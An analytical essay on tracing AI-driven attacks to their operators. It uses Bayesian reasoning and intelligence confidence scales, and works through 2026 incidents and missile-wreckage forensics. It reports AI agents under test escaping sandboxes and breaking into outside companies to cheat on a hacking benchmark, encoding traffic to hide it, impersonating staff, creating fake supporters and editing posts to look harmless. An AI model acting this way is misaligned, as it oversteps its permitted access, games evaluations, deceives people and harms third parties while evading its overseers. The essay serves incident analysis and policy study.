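# Forensic evidence for tracing an AI system's hostile action to its operators

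## What a victim must establish, and how sure it can be

Attribution means finding out who is responsible for a hostile act. Police investigating crimes and security agencies investigating computer intrusions can usually assume that a person intended the act. That assumption is unsafe when an AI system can carry out a long series of actions by itself. A victim may recover the machine and conclusively trace it to its owner, yet still not know whether anyone intended the attack.

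Suppose forty small armed aircraft cross a border one night and destroy a fuel depot, killing six soldiers. The wreckage carries the army markings of a neighbouring state, and relations with that state are bad. By morning, the neighbour's foreign ministry admits that the aircraft belong to its army, but says that an AI system was flying them on a surveillance patrol and that nobody ordered an attack. The victim's government has perhaps a few days to decide whether this was an act of war or an accident.

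Officials who have rehearsed a similar decision found that their response depended largely on who was to blame. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four exercises that the research organisation RAND ran in 2025. Current and former US officials and policy analysts played the president's senior security advisers in a scenario where a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. If China had done it, the players wanted to pre-empt Chinese moves elsewhere, for instance in the Taiwan Strait. If a runaway AI agent had done it, they wanted China's rapid help in locking down networks. They saw no way of doing both, although some measures, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure, made sense either way.

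In the second turn, set one week later, the organisers told the players that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible. The exercises are therefore good evidence that officials would badly want an attribution, but they don't show whether a week is long enough to get one. The players' main suspects were also easier to tell apart than the parties in the depot case, where the neighbour owns the system and describes itself as a bystander.

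### Models, harnesses and agents

A *model* is a program whose behaviour comes from training on large amounts of data rather than from rules that somebody wrote out. Training sets the values of a very large set of numbers, called the *weights*. Anyone with a copy of the weights and powerful enough computers can run the model. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, which makes the model *open-weight*. Others keep them private and act as a *provider*, running the model on their own servers and selling access through accounts.

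A model alone only turns inputs into outputs. To make it act, somebody has to write a *harness*, the software around the model that gives it instructions, a memory and tools such as a web browser, a command line or an aircraft's flight controls. The harness passes the model's output to a tool, returns the result to the model as a new input, and repeats. Model and harness together make an *agent*. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes agents as working over many turns, calling tools, changing the state of the systems they work on and adapting to intermediate results. If the harness saves its inputs, the model's written reasoning and each use of a tool, that record is a *transcript*. An investigator would rather have a transcript than almost any other evidence.

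The parts of an agent often come from different sources. One company may train the model, a hobbyist may write the harness, and an army may combine them and launch the agent. The party that matters most here is the *operator*, the state, unit, company or person that runs the system, whether or not it built any of it.

### Four questions

The victim of the depot attack has four things to establish:

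1. Was the attacker an AI system?
2. Which system or model was it?
3. Who was running it?
4. Was the act directed?

A *directed act* is one that someone with authority over the system ordered or knowingly set it to carry out. An *undirected act* is one that the system carried out without such direction, because it malfunctioned, misread its task, or pursued its own aims.

The opening question matters in the depot case because the neighbour's excuse works only if software was flying the aircraft. If human pilots had been steering them by remote control, the remaining doubt would be whether the pilots had orders, which is a familiar kind of doubt. A state that has ordered an attack therefore has a motive to blame an AI system that was never in control.

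Proof that an AI system carried out an attack does little to identify the system. After a break-in in July 2026, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the attack to an autonomous agent but did not identify the model. Five days later, the operator, OpenAI (2026), publicly identified the models as its own.

Identifying the model reveals more about its operator when fewer people can run it. Anyone with enough computers may be able to run an open-weight model. If a provider sells access to the model, the operator could be any customer or anyone who has stolen a customer's password. Identifying the model is strong evidence of a single operator only if one military keeps the model to itself, and even then someone may have copied the weights.

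Finally, identifying the operator does not establish what the operator intended. Herbert Lin, a Stanford scholar of cyber policy, separates three targets of attribution for computer intrusions: the machine, the human at the controls, and the party ultimately responsible. He argues that each involves some factual uncertainty, and that naming the responsible party is also largely a legal and political matter. The human at the controls normally knows what he or she is doing. When an AI system carries out the action, there may be no such person, and the victim then has to connect the machine to the responsible party without one.

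The line between directed and undirected acts is also less clear than the definitions suggest. A commander may order an AI system to "reduce the enemy's fuel supply" and leave the choice of target and date to the software. Suppose it chooses a depot across the border in peacetime. Under the definition above, whether he ordered that strike depends on what he knew the system would do with such an instruction, which is a fact about his mind as much as about the machine. If a captain launches the strike without telling his government, the act is directed even though the government did not order it. A state can also be to blame for an undirected act. If it flies an unreliable armed system along a tense border, it may be heavily liable for the result, whatever the evidence shows about orders.

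Evidence need not arrive in the order of the list. The neighbour's admission settles who was running the aircraft before anyone has looked at the model, and a recording of a general giving the order could settle both who was running it and the question of direction.

### Who holds the evidence

The victim starts with whatever fell on its territory or passed through its machines, such as wreckage, files an agent left behind, network logs and recordings of radio traffic. This material is most useful for establishing whether an AI system was involved, and it sometimes shows which one. "The victim" is usually several parties. Participants in the RAND exercises pointed out that the US government could see little of a hostile agent's behaviour directly and would need information from the owners and operators of the affected networks. Many also noted that the people best able to analyse AI systems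 work in private companies.

Third parties hold some of the evidence of the system's route. A drone may cross another country's radar coverage. An agent on the internet may work through rented servers or other people's accounts. In the Hugging Face case, the agents used one outside account as a relay and another to store data. The companies that provide these servers and accounts may have sign-up details, payment records and connection times, which are mainly evidence of who was running the system.

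If the operator rented its model, the provider can have something much closer to a transcript, because the instructions to the model and its outputs pass through the provider's servers under a particular account. An army that runs its own copy of the weights on its own computers leaves no such record with anyone else.

The operator holds nearly everything else, including the full transcript, the harness settings, the limits on permitted targets, the orders to the crew and the history of earlier malfunctions. These records bear most directly on whether the act was directed, and the operator has the strongest reason to withhold or doctor them. Showing them would clear an innocent operator, but it may still refuse because they would also reveal to its enemy how its weapons work.

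The operator cannot fully control the account of what happened. Lin observes that an attacker cannot be certain of concealing its identity either, and he treats that risk as what makes deterrence in cyberspace possible. The same ought to hold for a concealed order, since the person who gave it or the person who received it may talk.

### The odds rule

A piece of evidence can be excellent on one of the four questions and worthless on another. A standard result in probability, Bayes' rule, makes this exact. In its odds form it reads:

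posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Odds compare two rival hypotheses. Odds of 1 to 4 that an act was directed mean one chance in five, or 20%. The prior odds are those the analyst held before seeing the evidence, and the posterior odds are those the analyst should hold afterwards. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if one hypothesis is true than if its rival is true. With D for a directed act, U for an undirected one and E for the evidence, the rule is

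$\frac{P(D \mid E)}{P(U \mid E)} = \frac{P(D)}{P(U)} \times \frac{P(E \mid D)}{P(E \mid U)}$

where $P(E \mid D)$ is the probability of finding the evidence if the act was directed.

A laboratory might match serial numbers in the wreckage to a batch of flight computers that the neighbour's army bought. Before the neighbour admits anything, the match is powerful evidence about who was running the aircraft. To illustrate with invented figures, the probability of a match might be 0.9 if the neighbour was running it and 0.01 if someone else was, since they would have had to steal or forge the parts. The likelihood ratio is then 90, so an analyst who began at odds of 1 to 4 that the neighbour was the operator moves to 90 to 4, or about 96%.

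If the neighbour concedes that it owns the aircraft, the next question is whether it ordered the strike. The aircraft carry those serial numbers because the army bought them, long before the night in question. A match is therefore as probable after an ordered strike as after a malfunction, and the likelihood ratio is 0.9 divided by 0.9, or 1. An analyst's odds that the strike was ordered stay the same, whether they were even or 4 to 1. Matching more serial numbers would not change them.

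Proof of ownership feels like proof of guilt because evidence of ownership does raise the probability that the neighbour ordered the attack. The probability that it ordered the attack equals the probability that it was the operator, multiplied by the probability that it gave the order if it was the operator. If the second figure is 50%, raising the first from 20% to 96% raises the product from 10% to 48%. But ownership evidence alone can never raise the product above 50%, and once both sides agree on ownership, further evidence of it cannot raise the probability any more.

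The ratio is close to 1 but need not be exactly 1. A state planning a strike that it meant to deny might have filed off the serial numbers, so finding them intact is slight evidence that it did not order the strike. If intact numbers have a probability of 0.6 after an ordered strike and 0.9 after a malfunction, the ratio is two thirds, and even odds that the strike was ordered fall to 2 to 3, a probability of 40%. But a state that planned to admit the aircraft was its own and blame the software would leave the numbers alone. The correction is small, and its direction depends on which plan the analyst assumes.

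The neighbour's denial is also weak evidence, because a state would very probably deny the strike whether or not it had ordered it. Evidence shifts the odds that the neighbour directed the strike only if it is much more likely in one of those cases than in the other. A full assessment multiplies the ratios of these two probabilities for many pieces of evidence, taking care not to count any fact twice.

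### Probability and confidence

Intelligence services express likelihood on fixed verbal scales, rarely as odds, and separately state how good the basis for the judgement is. *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive of the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence known as ICD 203, sets out the American rules. The UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) sets out the British scale, called the "Probability Yardstick". Both scales have seven steps.

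| US term | US range | UK term | UK range |
|---|---|---|---|
| almost no chance | 1–5% | remote chance | above 0 to about 5% |
| very unlikely | 5–20% | highly unlikely | about 10–20% |
| unlikely | 20–45% | unlikely | about 25–35% |
| roughly even chance | 45–55% | realistic possibility | about 40% to below 50% |
| likely | 55–80% | likely or probable | about 55–75% |
| very likely | 80–95% | highly likely | about 80–90% |
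| almost certain | 95–99% | almost certain | about 95% to below 100% |

The scales nearly agree at the ends but diverge in the middle, where a judgement about direction is likely to fall. A 42% chance that the neighbour ordered the strike is "unlikely" on the US scale and a "realistic possibility" on the UK one, so the two allies could hold the same view of the evidence and appear to disagree.

Confidence is separate from likelihood, and ICD 203 forbids stating both in the same sentence. Under the directive, an analyst's confidence may reflect the logic and evidence behind a judgement, including the quantity and quality of the sources, and the analyst's understanding of the topic. British analysts rate their confidence as high, moderate or low after weighing the information base, the rigour of the analysis, and how complex and volatile the subject is. They also state where the remaining uncertainty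 comes from and, where appropriate, what would reduce it.

A statement in this style about the depot might read: "The neighbour's army was almost certainly operating the aircraft. Confidence is high, because the wreckage, the radar tracks and the neighbour's own admission agree. There is a roughly even chance that the strike was directed. Confidence is low, because the judgement rests on the neighbour's past conduct and on nothing recovered from the attack." One good piece of new evidence could overturn that second judgement, whereas an even chance that analysts had reached after reading a transcript and hearing from defectors on both sides of the matter would probably survive it.

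Likelihood and confidence are harder to keep separate than the rules suggest. A 2019 research note by the National Intelligence University, which trains US intelligence staff, criticized ICD 203 for never defining the confidence levels, which left agencies to use different criteria. All of them put the quality of sources first, but some also counted the number of assumptions, the difficulty of the question or the potential for deception, and most products seemed to default to "moderate". The note also argued that the two scales are distinct but not independent. An analyst can sensibly call an invasion probable with moderate confidence, but not almost certain with low confidence, because weak evidence cannot justify near-certainty. That seems right, and it means that a service with little evidence on direction should give a probability close to its prior.

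In cyber attribution the two ideas have partly merged. The Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity*, written for members of the US Congress, defines high confidence as a belief beyond reasonable doubt, with no viable alternative, that the named party is responsible. Moderate confidence means clear and convincing evidence with alternatives still possible, and low confidence means that the evidence points to an actor but has significant gaps. The upper two levels are largely statements about probability, so "high confidence" in an American announcement might carry either meaning. *Official public political attribution of cyber operations*, a study of how states publicly name attackers, found that governments gave a level of confidence or likelihood in only a few instances. Even then, the stated level may apply only to the identity of the operator, which nobody disputes in the depot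 case.

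## Attacks by AI agents in 2026 and what the victims could tell

For several days in July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, was in much the same position as the government in the depot example. Something had broken into its systems, and it had to work out what. The operator, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, could not help because it did not yet know that its own agents were responsible. When it found out, it published a long reconstruction from its internal records. Anyone can therefore compare what Hugging Face concluded from its own evidence with what OpenAI later found in its files, which is seldom possible when a state is the suspect.

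### What Hugging Face knew by 16 July

Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), published on 27 July, reports about 17,600 recovered actions, the earliest at 02:28 UTC on 9 July and the latest at 14:14 UTC on 13 July. The agents spent the first two days preparing elsewhere and entered Hugging Face's production systems on 11 July, according to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. That was their busiest day, with 7,677 actions. Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July.

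Several of Hugging Face's security tools detected signs of the intrusion while it was under way. *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), the IT firm noze's summary of the engineers' report, explains that nobody raised the priority of the alerts, so the separate signs were not connected in time.

The detailed record of what the agents did came largely from a sandbox outside Hugging Face. The agents had been working from this sandbox, an isolated computer for running untrusted code, which a customer of the cloud company Modal had left open to the public. While fighting off the intrusion, Hugging Face retrieved some of the agents' logs from the sandbox and matched them against the logs of its own platform. A victim without access to the attacker's staging machine would have had only its own logs to work from.

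The agents had encoded much of their traffic, which made the logs hard to read. noze reports that a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets that Hugging Face found after working out the encoding. Decoding thousands of actions by hand was impractical, so Hugging Face tried commercial AI models, but their safety filters blocked the work because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own computers, and estimates that this did in hours what would usually take days.

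On 16 July, three days after the agents' last action, Hugging Face published the disclosure that blamed an autonomous agent. The company had more than 17,000 recorded events from a swarm of short-lived sandboxes, and the harness appeared to be built on a security research tool. OpenAI's records later supported the disclosure's main conclusion.

Hugging Face could not identify the model the agents used. It suggested either a jailbroken hosted model, meaning a provider's model that somebody had tricked into ignoring its safety rules, or an unrestricted open-weight model. Both guesses were wrong. The agents ran partly on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, with its safeguards reduced for testing, but mostly on an unreleased research model that only a small number of OpenAI staff used.

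This mistake shows a limit of the odds rule, which can only compare hypotheses that somebody has thought of. The agent's willingness to attack anything was good evidence that it was not an ordinary commercial model with its safeguards on. But that willingness was equally consistent with a developer testing its own model and with the two candidates that Hugging Face named. Analysts who divided all their probability between those two could have become surer of a wrong answer as they gathered more evidence. They would have done better to reserve a fair share for "none of these".

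Hugging Face also did not know who was running the agents when it disclosed the intrusion and reported it to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. On 20 July, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) still attributed the attack to an agent framework without identifying an operator. Hugging Face had written as though somebody had ordered the attack, describing an "agentic attacker" that no usage policy restrained and a campaign of the sort that the security industry had been predicting.

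### How the two companies made the connection

After reading the disclosure, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer on 17 July to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data, according to its technical report on the incident. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which the software developer Simon Willison compiled from a talk OpenAI gave at the Black Hat security conference, dates this contact to 16 July.

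On 19 July a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity around Artifactory, an internal server from which its agents were supposed to fetch software packages. OpenAI did not yet see a connection with Hugging Face. Its investigators traced the activity to an account on an outside storage service, which OpenAI calls Organization 1, where the agents had been leaving files. They found passwords and access keys to Hugging Face's systems among the files.

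On 20 July OpenAI asked Hugging Face to replace those credentials. Hugging Face answered that it had already replaced two of them while responding to its own break-in. It said its investigation had also found the hostname of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the same Organization 1 account. OpenAI announced the next day that it was responsible.

The matching credentials alone would not have proved much, because some of the Hugging Face credentials that OpenAI's agents used were exposed on the public internet, where other intruders could have found them. OpenAI wrote only that the match meant the two companies might be investigating the same incident. Others could also have got into the Organization 1 account, since the agents had entered it with a leaked credential. But the three matches together made coincidence unlikely, because an unrelated intruder would have had to take the same credentials,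 use the same storage account and leave behind the name of OpenAI's server, all in the same few days.

OpenAI took a week from the last recorded action in Hugging Face's systems to make the connection, and it might easily have taken longer. The alert of 19 July concerned attacks by agents on OpenAI's own infrastructure, which by OpenAI's account had played no part in the compromise of Hugging Face. If the agents had stopped on 13 July, OpenAI might have had no reason to look. It had missed earlier chances. On 27 June, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, responders traced suspicious activity to agents in one of these tests, and on-call staff decided the test could continue. According to Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026), sources close to the investigation told Reuters that OpenAI noticed nothing until after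 somebody had notified the FBI.

If a reporter had asked OpenAI on 17 July whether its agents had attacked Hugging Face, an honest spokesperson would probably have said no and been wrong. A government that denies in the first few days that one of its AI systems carried out an attack may also be mistaken because it hasn't yet looked in the right place, or it may be lying, and the victim can't easily tell which. If the government reverses itself a week later, that is not good evidence that the first statement was a lie.

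### Could Hugging Face have identified OpenAI by itself?

Hugging Face had some strong leads. The hostname connected the intrusion to a server at a particular company. The agents' logs included submissions to an evaluation, a test that measures what a model can do, and few criminals would submit answers to one. The intruder had also searched for the answers to a hacking test called ExploitGym. Someone could have guessed from these facts that an AI developer was testing a model, and from the hostname which developer it was.

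It isn't public whether Hugging Face had noticed the hostname before 20 July, or how it interpreted it. The natural interpretation would have been that OpenAI was another victim. Intruders routinely pass through other companies' machines, and one who was using OpenAI's server as a relay would have left the same hostname. The hostname therefore shows that OpenAI's server was involved but is almost no evidence of whether OpenAI was running the agents, just as the serial numbers in the depot example are almost no evidence of an order. In mid-July, before any AI company had admitted to an accident on this scale, most analysts would probably have thought an outside intruder more likely. OpenAI's first question to Hugging Face was based on a similar assumption.

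The outside accounts would at first have misled an investigator. The Organization 1 account belonged to an innocent user whose credential had leaked, and the Modal sandbox belonged to an innocent customer, so sign-up details and payment records would have identified them rather than OpenAI. Connection records are more promising, because they might have shown traffic arriving from OpenAI's network. Police can compel companies to hand over such records, and Hugging Face had already gone to law enforcement, so investigators would probably have questioned OpenAI within weeks.

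Investigators would still have needed OpenAI's answers. Only OpenAI's records linked the hostname to a particular test run, identified the main model, and contained the instructions the agents had received. No outsider had ever seen the main model, so investigators could not have compared the agents' behaviour with a known sample. With help from the police, Hugging Face could probably have identified OpenAI without the company's help. But it probably could not have shown that OpenAI was the operator rather than another victim, or established whether anyone ordered the attack.

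### What the agents were after

By 27 July, Hugging Face's engineers had inferred that the whole intrusion was an attempt to cheat on the test by going after the answers instead of solving the problems. The only customer content they found the agents had accessed was five datasets whose names and files suggested a connection to ExploitGym or to CyberGym, another hacking benchmark. Sabotage seems an unlikely motive, because Adrien Carreira, one of the engineers, told Fortune that every destructive command the agents sent to Hugging Face's cloud services was in a mode that simulates the action without performing it (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*).

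OpenAI had published the same interpretation six days before Hugging Face, describing its models in a 21 July announcement as "hyperfocused" on solving ExploitGym. The companies' agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Hugging Face published second and OpenAI had contributed to its report. noze also pointed out at the time that the timeline was consistent with OpenAI's explanation, but that this was still one party's account and no independent forensic examination had confirmed it. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research later examined the agents' behaviour themselves.

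The first accounts of the break-in also disagreed. The Record noted that OpenAI and Hugging Face described materially different routes into the same systems. Both companies turned out to be describing parts of one long chain of steps, and each had at first seen mainly the part at its own end. After a real attack, two honest accounts may well differ in the same way, and a hurried government could mistake the difference for proof of a cover-up.

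Some of what the agents took is also what a spy would want. By OpenAI's count, they downloaded four of Hugging Face's private code repositories, and they collected credentials for its private network and internal messaging system. Agents looking for test answers might gather all of this in passing. The five datasets are better evidence of the agents' purpose because a spy would have had little interest in them.

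Even a firm conclusion about the purpose of the intrusion would not establish whether anyone had ordered it. The datasets suggest that somebody had set the agents a hacking test, but they don't show whether that person had told the agents to steal the answers or had meant them to stay inside the laboratory. A rival AI developer that wanted to inflate its score could have sent agents to take the same files. The evidence against such an order comes from OpenAI, which said its staff had told the agents to break into the test's targets and had used network restrictions to try to confine them to a closed environment. On that account, nobody directed the intrusion.

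### If the model had been Chinese

On 3 August, in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) asked readers to imagine that a Chinese company's model had carried out the attack. "This would be an international crisis," he wrote. He also asked why the American authorities were not charging OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. He compared the incident to the Morris worm, a program that escaped from a student's experiment in 1988 and disabled a good part of the early internet.

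His hypothetical is useful because it changes only the suspect and keeps the physical and digital evidence the same, including the logs, the five datasets and the simulated commands. With a different suspect, people would have a different view of how likely an order was before they looked at the evidence.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the theft of test answers and the caution with destructive commands are ten times as likely after an accident as after an ordered attack. An analyst who began with odds of 1 to 50 that OpenAI had ordered a break-in at another American company would end at 1 to 500. An analyst who began with odds of 2 to 1 that a Chinese company had attacked Hugging Face on somebody's orders would end at 1 to 5, or about 17%. Both would have used the evidence correctly, but the Chinese company would still be under serious suspicion and under far more pressure than OpenAI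 to open its files.

OpenAI was a customer of Hugging Face, had made contact itself and was sharing what it had found, so Hugging Face's leaders had ample reason to believe it. On the day of the announcement Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said "we strongly believe there was no malicious intent", almost a week before his engineers published their own analysis. If a Chinese laboratory had telephoned on 20 July with the same files, it might have persuaded the engineers, but it seems less likely that it would have persuaded Congress. A company that expected to be disbelieved might not have called at all.

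ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, found that some Chinese commentators were quick to present the incident as dangerous American AI out of control. They contrasted OpenAI's conduct with Hugging Face's use of a Chinese open model to clean up. But they accepted that it was an accident, which is more generous than Schneier expected Americans to be in the reverse case. OpenAI's agents had not broken into a Chinese company, so the incident isn't evidence of how Beijing would have reacted if they had.

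### Other attacks in 2026

After OpenAI's admission, other developers checked their own records. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler compared the early disclosures. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reviewed 141,006 past test runs and found that its models had broken into three outside organisations from a test environment that should not have been connected to the internet. None of the three had noticed. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, had deliberately given its agents internet access and found that one had tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. In the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, Meta also disclosed that its models had hacked real systems during pre-release testing.

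More cases have come to light since October. The Straits Times' *Rogue AI agents broke into Indian firms' live systems, government says* (2026) includes a statement by India's cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, that models under test had read confidential records at Indian organisations. The AI companies reported all of these intrusions, and none of the affected organisations had detected them. The article also says that OpenAI apologised after one of its agents hacked an Australian government website.

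Later in October, the research company Trajectory Labs gave agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. AndreyEx's Russian-language *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт* (2026) reports that about forty of them then probed the live website of Epoch AI, whose mathematics benchmark they were supposed to be answering. At the end of the month, an agent took customer records from WorkOS, which sells tools to software developers. Bot Mutiny's *WorkOS AI Agent Escaped Sandbox, Pulled Customer Data* (2026) gives the company's explanation that a security researcher's agent had escaped from a test environment. That explanation rests on the word of the researcher, who came forward.

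People directed at least one of the publicised attacks. Cathedral, a start-up that works on cyber operations for the US government, sent agents into Anthropic's business systems and then submitted the results to Anthropic's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for finding security flaws. TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours* reports that Anthropic accused the start-up of breaking the programme's rules by not disclosing everything it had done.

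| Operator | Target | When the agents acted | Who noticed, and how | When the target learned who the operator was |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Three organisations | April 2026 onwards | Anthropic, in a review of old test runs after 21 July | 27 July |
| UK AI Security Institute | Open-source project on GitHub | 25–28 July | The institute, on 28 July, from traffic leaving its own system | GitHub knew before 4 August |
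| AI companies that CERT-In did not name | Indian organisations | Before 15 October | The AI companies | Before 15 October |
| Trajectory Labs | Epoch AI | 20 October | Epoch AI, from suspicious activity on its website | By 16 November |
| A security researcher | WorkOS | 25–30 October | WorkOS, on 30 October, from a surge in queries | By 6 November |
| Cathedral | Anthropic | Over less than 12 hours | Anthropic, in part, from its own monitoring | When Cathedral reported itself |

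Hugging Face, Epoch AI and WorkOS noticed for themselves that something was wrong, whereas the Indian organisations and Anthropic's three targets learned of the break-ins only when an AI company told them. Anthropic's earliest intrusion had gone unnoticed for about three months. Conspicuous activity seems to have given agents away. WorkOS saw nothing when the agent first got in on 25 October, and reacted on the day the agent began taking records in bulk. A careful agent that took only a little might have stayed hidden much longer.

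Noticing an attack did not tell the victims who was behind it. WorkOS learned from the researcher that an agent had escaped. If the company had only identified the software, it might have blamed the wrong people. The agent ran on ARTEX, a framework for testing computer security with AI. Bot Mutiny notes that the security company CrowdStrike had reported a China-linked group using ARTEX agents, and that a hacker had used them against South Korean banks. An analyst who identified the framework in early November would have first suspected a foreign intelligence service or a bank hacker, and probably would not have considered a careless researcher.

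Epoch AI tried questioning the agents by opening a channel through which they could message its staff. In three hours it received 487 messages, along with 36,411 requests to a test address it had set up for them. Some of the agents posed as Epoch employees. Despite this unusual amount of contact with its attackers, Epoch could not independently confirm which model they were using. Trajectory Labs supplied the name Gemini 4 Argon, a Google model. This suggests that missing logs and an unreleased model were not the only reasons the model in the Hugging Face case could not be named in July.

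In the British case, according to Lowenstein Sandler's summary, the agent created fake accounts to make it look as if other people supported its contribution. After a human reviewer questioned the code, it edited its earlier public posts to look harmless. Anyone who examined the project's public pages after that would have seen a record the agent had altered. An alert on the institute's own network, which the project's maintainers could not see, caught the agent.

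### Who is missing from the sample

Nearly all these cases became public because the operator came forward. The operators were companies, a government testing body and a lone researcher, and none was an army or an intelligence service. Most incidents happened during security tests in which the operator had asked the agents to attack something and had often switched off some safeguards. The cases are not independent of one another, since Anthropic searched its records because of OpenAI's disclosure and several incidents trace back to a single contractor. *This team accidentally let AIs loose to attack companies* (Centers, 2026), published by the conservative outlet Blaze Media, reports that Irregular, which builds imitation networks for testing models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, had left some of those networks connected to the real internet.

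The disclosed incidents therefore cannot show whether most attacks by AI agents are accidents. If ten of a hundred attacks were accidents and ninety were ordered, and eight of the ten careless operators came forward but only one of the ninety attackers did, the public would hear about nine cases. Eight of those nine, or 89%, would be accidents, although the true share was 10%. These numbers are invented, and the real share could be higher or lower. Operators do sometimes admit to ordered attacks, as Cathedral did, but Cathedral had a bounty to claim.

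Attacks with a hostile operator do occur, but they leave outsiders much less to study. CERT-In found attackers deliberately using freely available AI tools to break into Indian systems for money. Bureau of AI's *AI agent swarm reportedly bypassed MFA* (2026) reports a claim by David Kennedy, a former hacker for the US National Security Agency, that agents stole data from one of his clients and encrypted its entire file system within fourteen minutes, and that the client took about four and a half hours to notice. Kennedy did not name the client, and nobody has independently verified his account. If it is accurate, the client was in the same position as Hugging Face on 16 July, except that its attacker had every reason not to contact it.

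The missing cases also affect what can be inferred from the July experiment about a victim's chances of tracing an attack. Hugging Face found OpenAI's server name because no person had planned the route and thought to hide it. A military operator that expected an investigation would have removed such traces or replaced them with somebody else's, so Hugging Face probably had better evidence than the victim of a competent state attack would find on its own machines. But Hugging Face is a private company, and a government could also draw on intercepted communications, informants and its allies' intelligence, none of which played any known part in July.

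## Recovered hardware

A drone or missile that comes down leaves the victim its engine, its circuit boards and sometimes its memory. The victims of the 2026 software intrusions had little to examine except logs, and Hugging Face found its best logs on a computer that belonged to someone else. Investigators can usually identify the type and maker of a drone or missile within days. Finding out where it came from takes longer, and in recent cases the wreckage has seldom settled whether anyone meant to send it there.

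### From fragments to a factory

On 30 July 2026, during a large Russian attack on Ukraine, a cruise missile flew about 95 km into Poland and exploded in a field. According to 24.hu's *Oroszként azonosították a Lengyelországban lezuhant drónt* (2026), investigators collected fragments from a crater about ten metres wide and five metres deep, and identified the missile as a Kh-101 from parts of its engine and onboard electronics. They also took soil samples, from which a laboratory can determine the explosive. A Ukrainian weapons expert arrived that afternoon and agreed about the type. The next day the Lublin prosecutor's office announced that a plant in Moscow Oblast had built the missile between April and June, according to Euromaidan Press' *The Russian missile that hit Poland was made only months earlier* (2026).

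In this case the missile's type alone pointed to its user. InternetUA's *Росія могла навмисно запустити ракету Х-101 на територію Польщі наприкінці липня* (2026) reports the Polish military commentator Michał Fiszer's argument that a Kh-101 can be traced to Russia because only Russia uses it and nobody could counterfeit one, whereas a drone can be faked.

The date of manufacture makes a false trail even harder to believe. Three more Kh-101s came down in Poland on 20 November. According to Defence24's *Not drones. Three Kh-101 missiles struck Poland*, prosecutors traced all three to a plant in Dubna, near Moscow, and dated them to the fourth quarter of 2026, so they were about seven weeks old at most. Anyone trying to frame Russia would have had to obtain three missiles almost straight from the production line.

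Recovered electronic parts usually lead to a seller rather than to the military that used them. In August 2026 Ukrainian military intelligence reported finding an Nvidia Jetson, a small computer for running AI models, in Russia's new S-71M missile. OODA Loop's *Ukraine says Nvidia Jetson gear found in Russian S-71M missile* points out that this version went on sale a year after Nvidia stopped selling directly to Russia, so it probably arrived through resellers. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, covers 705 AI-related parts from Russian unmanned systems. American firms supplied 57% of the processors and 69% of the memory, so the nationality of a chip's maker is poor evidence of who operated the weapon.

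Ukrainian intelligence traces recovered parts mainly to help governments cut off the supply, according to ArmyInform's *Nvidia Jetson Microcomputer Found in Russia’s New Monokhrom Missile* (2026). A chip's serial number can help identify the operators only if a reseller kept a record of the buyer.

Radio equipment can reveal more about the user's plans. A drone that uses mobile phone networks needs a modem and a SIM card that works where the drone will fly. Ukrainian investigators found a Ukrainian SIM card in the V2U, a Russian attack drone, according to Defence Blog's *Ukraine finds NVIDIA, Sony parts in Russian AI-powered drone*. The phone company may know where somebody bought the card and when it connected. The size of the fuel tank limits how far away the drone could have been launched.

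A drone's flight computer is the best source on its route and launch point if its memory survives. In January 2026 North Korea forced down a South Korean drone and published flight data and video that it said came from the aircraft. Particle's *North Korea Alleges South Korean Drone Breach as Seoul Denies Military Role* gives the route, which began at Ganghwa, west of Seoul, and passed over the North Korean city of Kaesong.

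### Przewodów: a missile that both sides used

On 15 November 2022, while Russia was attacking Ukraine, a missile hit a grain facility in Przewodów, a Polish village 6 km from the Ukrainian border, and killed two people. Analysts soon identified a fragment as part of a 5V55, a missile for the Soviet-designed S-300 air defence system, which both Russia and Ukraine had. European Security & Defence's *Assessing the causes of the Przewodow incident* (2022) noted that a factory near St Petersburg had made most 5V55s, but one on the edge of Kyiv had also made them. It therefore criticised the New York Times for calling the missile "Russian-made" so early.

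Investigators could still infer from the missile's type how far it could have flown. Rappler, citing sources who spoke to the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita, reports that this missile has a range of 75 to 90 km and that no Russian launcher was close enough to reach the village. The debris, combined with knowledge of where the Russian army stood that day, therefore left only Ukrainian launchers within range.

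There was little other evidence. Ukraine denied that the missile was its own and, according to the same newspaper, gave the Polish investigators no material. According to Espreso, the Polish prime minister said that camera footage did not confirm the launch point. Poland's justice minister confirmed on 28 September 2023, more than ten months after the strike, that the missile belonged to Ukraine. The Kyiv Independent's *Polish government confirms Ukrainian air defense missile fell on Polish soil* (2023) also cites Rzeczpospolita's account that Ukraine had fired two missiles to intercept the Russian attack.

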